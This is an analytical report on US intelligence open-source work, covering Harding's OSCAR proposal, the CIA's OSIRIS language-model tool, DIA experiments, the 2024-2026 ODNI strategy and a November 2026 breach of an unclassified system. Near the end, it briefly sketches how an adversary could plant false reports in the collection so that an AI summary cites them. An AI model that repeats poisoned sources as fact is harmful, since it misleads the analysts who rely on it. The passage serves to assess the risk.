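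But Usher's solution also leaves open how OSINT would get more money. Participants agreed that the IC's total budget was unlikely to grow, so any increase would have to come from other disciplines. Nobody said which, apart from a quip about going without another satellite. Usher's director could protect money already assigned to OSINT, but taking money from satellites would still require the White House, Congress and the director of national intelligence.

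The IC has reorganised often enough to test Harding's view. It could compare units whose leaders gained rank but not control of money with units whose leaders gained both, to see which received more resources over the next five years and which kept them when budgets fell.

### Data on Americans

Wood wanted the IC to use commercial data that includes Americans, because companies and foreign adversaries already have it and because spies, traffickers and stolen technology cross borders. She thought this justified amending the National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, and suggested that the change might include a domestic intelligence agency, partly to address concern about police access to the data. Harding disagreed, warning that this was a "third rail", and Barrett tended to agree with Harding.

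This data is hard to avoid in practice. Two months earlier, Harding had written that large datasets rarely identify which people in them are American, and that removing the Americans is often hard or impossible. She wanted OSINT officials to agree with Congress on appropriate uses and protections. A strict reading of "third rail" would therefore rule out many datasets that are mostly about foreigners, while her earlier position would allow some of them under agreed rules.

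Moving the work outside government would not remove the privacy problem, because a person whose location history reaches an intelligence officer loses the same privacy whether an agency or a contractor bought it. According to Favere, Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer, argues that legal limits on Americans' data prevent the agencies from copying what private firms do, which is one reason he favours a consortium. But privacy law can restrict companies too, and Gordy said Janes's compliance with EU rules limits what it can report on individuals.

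This disagreement is partly about values, and the participants agreed that the White House and Congress must set the limit. Evidence could still show the drawbacks of each choice. Independent reviewers could rerun closed foreign-intelligence cases with and without the Americans' records, then count the leads that disappeared and how many uninvolved Americans' records an analyst had opened to find those leads. If few leads disappeared, Wood's case for changing the law would be much weaker.

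### Harding's argument after 2022

In 2022 Harding wrote mainly about getting a tool to analysts, so her recommendations dealt with cloud security, contracts and permission to fail. By 2024 the CIA had its own AI tool, OSIRIS, and she was arguing about who should lead OSINT and how senior that person should be. Her emphasis had changed more than her views, since she had always wanted leaders to take the first step. The shift brought her closer to the critics who blamed leadership and structure, although she still opposed the separate agency many of them wanted.

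Harding's April 2026 CSIS commentary, *How Open-Source, Real-Time Data Can Defeat China*, moves from organising OSINT to using it abroad. China was already part of her case in the 2022 report, which contrasted an estimated 100,000 Chinese science and technology intelligence officials, working mostly on open sources, with an estimated 100 Americans. In 2026, however, she emphasises that the United States can show unclassified evidence to other governments, including China's. If open data reveals the companies and routes that supply the fentanyl trade, for example, American diplomats can show it to Beijing and press for action without exposing a secret source.

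The commentary also recommends collecting real-time data on local opinion, so that American officials can see which messages work in countries where China is seeking influence. Only a small part of it is about OSINT, and the rest covers messaging and emergency plans for economic warfare. Harding was summarising a discussion series with 58 participants, so not every idea is hers. Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company, supported the project. She does not return to the question of who should run OSINT.

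## What the agencies have done since 2022

### OSIRIS, the nearest thing to OSCAR

The CIA's Open Source Enterprise has built a tool, OSIRIS, that does part of what Harding proposed. *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023) reported in September 2023 that the unit would soon give the intelligence agencies this ChatGPT-style program for searching public information. OSIRIS reached initial operation before the end of that year. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 IC organisations were using it by May 2024.

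OSIRIS works only on public and commercial material. Ewbank (2024), who ran the CIA's digital directorate from 2019 until early 2024, describes the process in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. AI programs first sort, translate and transcribe what the unit collects. A large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, then summarises the results, and analysts can ask further questions through a chatbot. According to TheBlaze, Randy Nixon said before the launch that users would be able to see the original information and that the chatbot's answers would include sources.

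Sources matter because language models generate false statements. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Bajak that such a model was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to bias and falsehoods. He said analysts had to know "with absolute certainty where the information comes from." References make a summary quicker to check, but analysts still need time to check it, which the 364-hour estimate leaves out.

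The published descriptions match OSCAR unevenly:

| What OSCAR would do | What CIA officials have described |
|---|---|
| Gather open material before anyone asks | OSIRIS draws on a large collection that specialists have curated |
| Translate foreign text | AI programs translate and transcribe, including from video |
| Search satellite images for vehicles and units | Not among the functions they list for OSIRIS |
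| Flag new or unusual items | An alert system at the CIA, which they describe separately from OSIRIS |
| Summarise | OSIRIS writes annotated summaries |
| Draft an item for the analyst to correct | OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" |
| Run on unclassified commercial cloud | OSIRIS uses unclassified data and several companies' models; they do not name the host |

Harding valued flagging most, but the evidence that OSIRIS does it is weak. A chatbot answers analysts' questions, whereas OSCAR was supposed to alert them to events they had not asked about, such as a troop movement. The CIA had software that did something similar before OSIRIS. Linda Weissgold, who retired as the agency's deputy director for analysis in 2023, told Bajak that AI was already alerting off-duty analysts to possibly important developments. Because the developments were classified, the alerts could only prompt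 analysts to come in and look.

The gap in drafting is smaller than it appears in the table, because Harding never wanted software to make the final judgment and an annotated summary could supply much of the "bones" she had in mind. At the June 2024 roundtable, she wanted the IC to expand its use of tools like OSIRIS, including to identify biased sources and find new insights. She therefore treated OSIRIS as a good start on her idea.

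The similarity between the names OSIRIS and OSCAR is not evidence that Harding inspired OSIRIS. Ewbank credits the Open Source Enterprise's decades of expertise and curated data, and doesn't mention Harding's report. The success of ChatGPT, which came out after the report, is a simpler explanation for the timing.

The officials' accounts also don't show how well OSIRIS works. Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run" in an interview published by Fortune (2024), but he was praising his own agency's product. OSIRIS has thousands of users, which suggests that analysts find it worth opening. Neither Ewbank nor Bajak gives a figure for the hours it saves, the mistakes in its summaries or the important items it misses, so Harding's figure of 364 hours remains untested.

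### The DIA's experiments

The best public figures come from a DIA project that is older than Harding's report. In 2019, the agency's Sable Spear operation hired Rhombus Power to study Chinese fentanyl trafficking, mostly from internet and dark-web data. According to Bajak, the company's AI found twice as many companies and five times as many people in illegal or suspicious trade as human-only analysis did. It also wrote summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases.

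These figures count names, and a looser definition of "suspicious" would also produce more of them. To show that the AI was better, the DIA would have to report how many of the extra people were later confirmed by investigators as traffickers. Still, Sable Spear supports Harding's claim that much of the technology already existed in 2022. US officials also gave the results to Beijing and urged a crackdown, the use of open evidence that Harding recommended in 2026.

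The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has since given its open-source work a more formal structure. Its *Defense OSINT Strategy 2024–2028* assigns a Defense Open Source Council to set standards, track progress and coordinate the military's OSINT units. Ahlskog chaired the council when the strategy came out. Edwards (2026) reported in July, in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*, that the agency had expanded its AI and OSINT work to help analysts with growing volumes of data. This does not yet show that the agency's reporting has become faster or more accurate.

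### The plan for 2024 to 2026

ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, the intelligence community's first OSINT strategy, came out in March 2024 and covers the period to 2026. ("INT" is officials' shorthand for an intelligence discipline.) Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, and William Burns, then CIA director, signed it, according to Federal News Network. The strategy aims to coordinate purchases and share data, manage collection jointly, develop new tools, and train a workforce with common standards.

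For the first aim, the agencies would list their public and commercial data in one central catalogue, give it standard labels and build common platforms for using it. They would also review how much people used each purchase and what difference it made to their work. The difference to their work is harder to measure than usage but more important, because a dataset about a quiet border might go unopened for months before it provides the first warning of an attack.

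In her CSIS commentary, Harding understood the catalogue as a central place where the whole IC could get open-source data. The strategy's wording is more cautious. Under the strategy, everyone should be able to *discover* the data, subject to security rules. If an analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sees in the catalogue that the DIA has bought ship-tracking records, the NGA avoids paying for them again only if the DIA's licence covers her and the NGA's legal authorities allow the use. Harding recognised that agencies' authorities differ, a problem a catalogue cannot solve.

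Joint collection management is meant to stop agencies from duplicating each other's work or sending a spy after something already public. The agencies would compare what they collect with their priority requirements, then decide which of them is best placed to fill each gap. They also planned a new system to show everyone's requirements and collection efforts together. It would save effort, but an intruder could use it to see what the IC wants to know and can't yet find.

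The third aim comes closest to Harding's report. ODNI wants the agencies to test new tools on unclassified systems, which present "fewer risks and barriers than classified networks." Harding welcomed this in 2024, but by then she described the unclassified systems as a test bed from which the best tools could move up to classified ones, whereas OSCAR would have kept the tools on the unclassified systems, next to the data. Agencies could do both by moving copies of the software up to work on secret reporting and leaving the bulk open data where it is. If they moved the data as well, they would repeat the copying that she criticised in 2022.

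On training, the strategy partly answers Favere's question about whether the craft needs data skills or regional knowledge. It calls for both, along with new methods for dealing with AI's inaccuracies. It doesn't give a ratio of linguists to data specialists, and the argument over funding would start with that ratio.

Responsibility for OSINT is still divided among the agencies. The CIA director delegates daily management to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. The DIA manages OSINT for defence intelligence, and ODNI's OSINT executive helps develop policy and coordinate requests for resources. The Open Source Enterprise also chairs the National Open Source Committee, which represents all the agencies and wrote the strategy.

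### "Write the checks"

Harding called the strategy an essential first step towards making OSINT a serious discipline again. She praised its early attention to making contractors' systems work together, since each contract tends to bring its own data standards. She found the public version lacking in detail, but noted that a classified one was coming.

Harding's main condition was funding. Datasets, reliable AI tools and structuring data are expensive, and Congress had alternately funded and underfunded OSINT. She wanted members to examine the requests carefully and then "write the checks." The public strategy includes no budget, so a reader cannot tell which of its promises the agencies could afford.

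The strategy also has no deadlines. ODNI promised a separate action plan with milestones and measures of success, which the agencies would update each year. In 2024, Pulju credited the National Open Source Committee with notable achievements in coordinating data purchases, listing the available tools and setting common training, but gave no numbers. The strategy's period is now ending, and its official web page, *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, is on an archived site that ODNI no longer updates. The agencies may still be following the plan, but without public milestones, an outsider cannot tell how much of it they have completed.

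The strategy adopts fewer of Harding's more practical recommendations from 2022. It contains no tours for security officers at cloud companies, no from-scratch review of buying rules and no target for failed projects. The closest matches to her call for risk-taking are the passage on low-side testing and a statement that the speed of innovation will be a critical measure of success. The strategy does promise a way to deliver OSINT to the rest of the government, which Harding supported in 2024. It also commits the agencies to a framework for commercially available information and to protecting privacy and civil liberties, in line with her request for principles to govern the technology.

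OSIRIS only partly fits Harding's buying policy. She wanted agencies to prove that anything they built was better than what they could buy. The CIA built OSIRIS, but with commercial models inside it, and Mulchandani said the agency was trying all the major ones without committing to any because they kept overtaking each other. A statement of objectives is supposed to protect this freedom to change models, but he was describing the agency's practice, not the terms of its contracts.

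### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers had broken into a system the agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the CIA and at least two other agencies had recently discovered the breach, which exposed some of their unclassified information. Two people familiar with the breach identified the others as ODNI and the NGA.

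Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, that the intruders had reached no classified information and that the problem was resolved. It was unclear who they were or what they had compromised. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, added that it was unclear how they had breached the system. The reporters did not name the system or say whether it ran on commercial cloud. OSIRIS fits the general description, but other tools could too.

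Officials said little in public. An ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems," according to WSB-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). The CIA declined to comment to several news organisations, but a CIA official told the *Washington Examiner* that "a disruption to an unclassified network" had been resolved, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a person familiar with the breach as saying that the exposure was limited.

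These statements are mostly about whether systems kept working. Someone can copy an entire database without disrupting anything, so an agency could truthfully report no disruption after such a theft. Similarly, "resolved" can mean that the intruder no longer has access, but nobody can take back what the intruder has already read.

Investigators did not know who carried out the attack. According to The Straits Times, two people said early signs suggested China, including the apparent use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026. Beijing routinely denies such attacks. The tool is weak evidence of the attacker's nationality because it has been publicly available since July, and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world.

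### What the breach means for Harding's security argument

Harding had asked the agencies to accept a small risk on unclassified systems, arguing that a breach would reveal little and that commercial cloud could be safer than a classified network. The loss of the system's contents helps test the first claim wherever the system was hosted, but the breach helps test the second only if the system ran on commercial cloud.

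Ben Bernstein, who manages advisers at the security company Huntress, made the case against her in comments to Starks. He had no inside knowledge of the breach, but he thought that an adversary who could see analysts' searches would get "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots." He added that such systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the internet. This is a problem for OSCAR wherever it is hosted, because it has to reach the public data it gathers.

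In Harding's favour, nobody has reported damage to classified systems, and the separation was meant to keep secrets off unclassified networks. There is also some truth in the joke at the 2024 roundtable that one could guess the official priorities in ten minutes.

The joke doesn't apply to blind spots. An outsider can guess that the United States watches Chinese shipyards, but not which one its analysts have overlooked. If a log stolen from the low side contained 400 searches about one yard and none about another, Beijing might move sensitive work to the second. That would be risky, because a spy or a satellite might already be covering the second yard, which could be why analysts hadn't researched it in open sources.

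Both sides argue about searches, but such a system might also hold data bought from companies. That data can reveal a lot about individuals, especially when combined, and its exposure would harm them even if an adversary learned nothing about American priorities. An intruder who could also change records might do even more damage. A foreign government could plant a false report in the collection, and an AI summary could then cite it. An analyst who checked the citation would find the same false report. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

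How far the breach counts against Harding depends on what the intruders took and how long they stayed. Copies of news articles would support her view that the risk is small. Months of search logs, analysts' notes or requests from the classified side would be much worse for it, particularly if nobody had disguised the searches. She also argued that commercial cloud has more people watching for attackers. If the system was on commercial cloud, detection by the provider within hours would support that argument, while an intrusion lasting months would show that the extra people had not helped.

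Investigators would also need to identify who made the mistake. A flaw in a provider's own service would weaken the case for trusting that provider. If an agency had set up its account badly, the breach would show a lack of skill at using rented computing, and might strengthen the case for sending security officers to learn from providers. A breach of the agencies' own unclassified servers would not weaken the case for commercial cloud and might even strengthen it.

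One breach is not enough to show whether classified or unclassified networks are safer. That would require counting the intrusions on comparable systems of both kinds over the same years and measuring the damage from each, and agencies have good reasons to keep the classified figures secret. Cooper reports that Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, said in November 2026 that hackers with AI tools could now attack on an unprecedented scale. If he is right, a risk that was small when Harding wrote in 2022 may be larger today, and the agencies would have to reassess it before deciding how much open-source work to put on systems connected to the internet.
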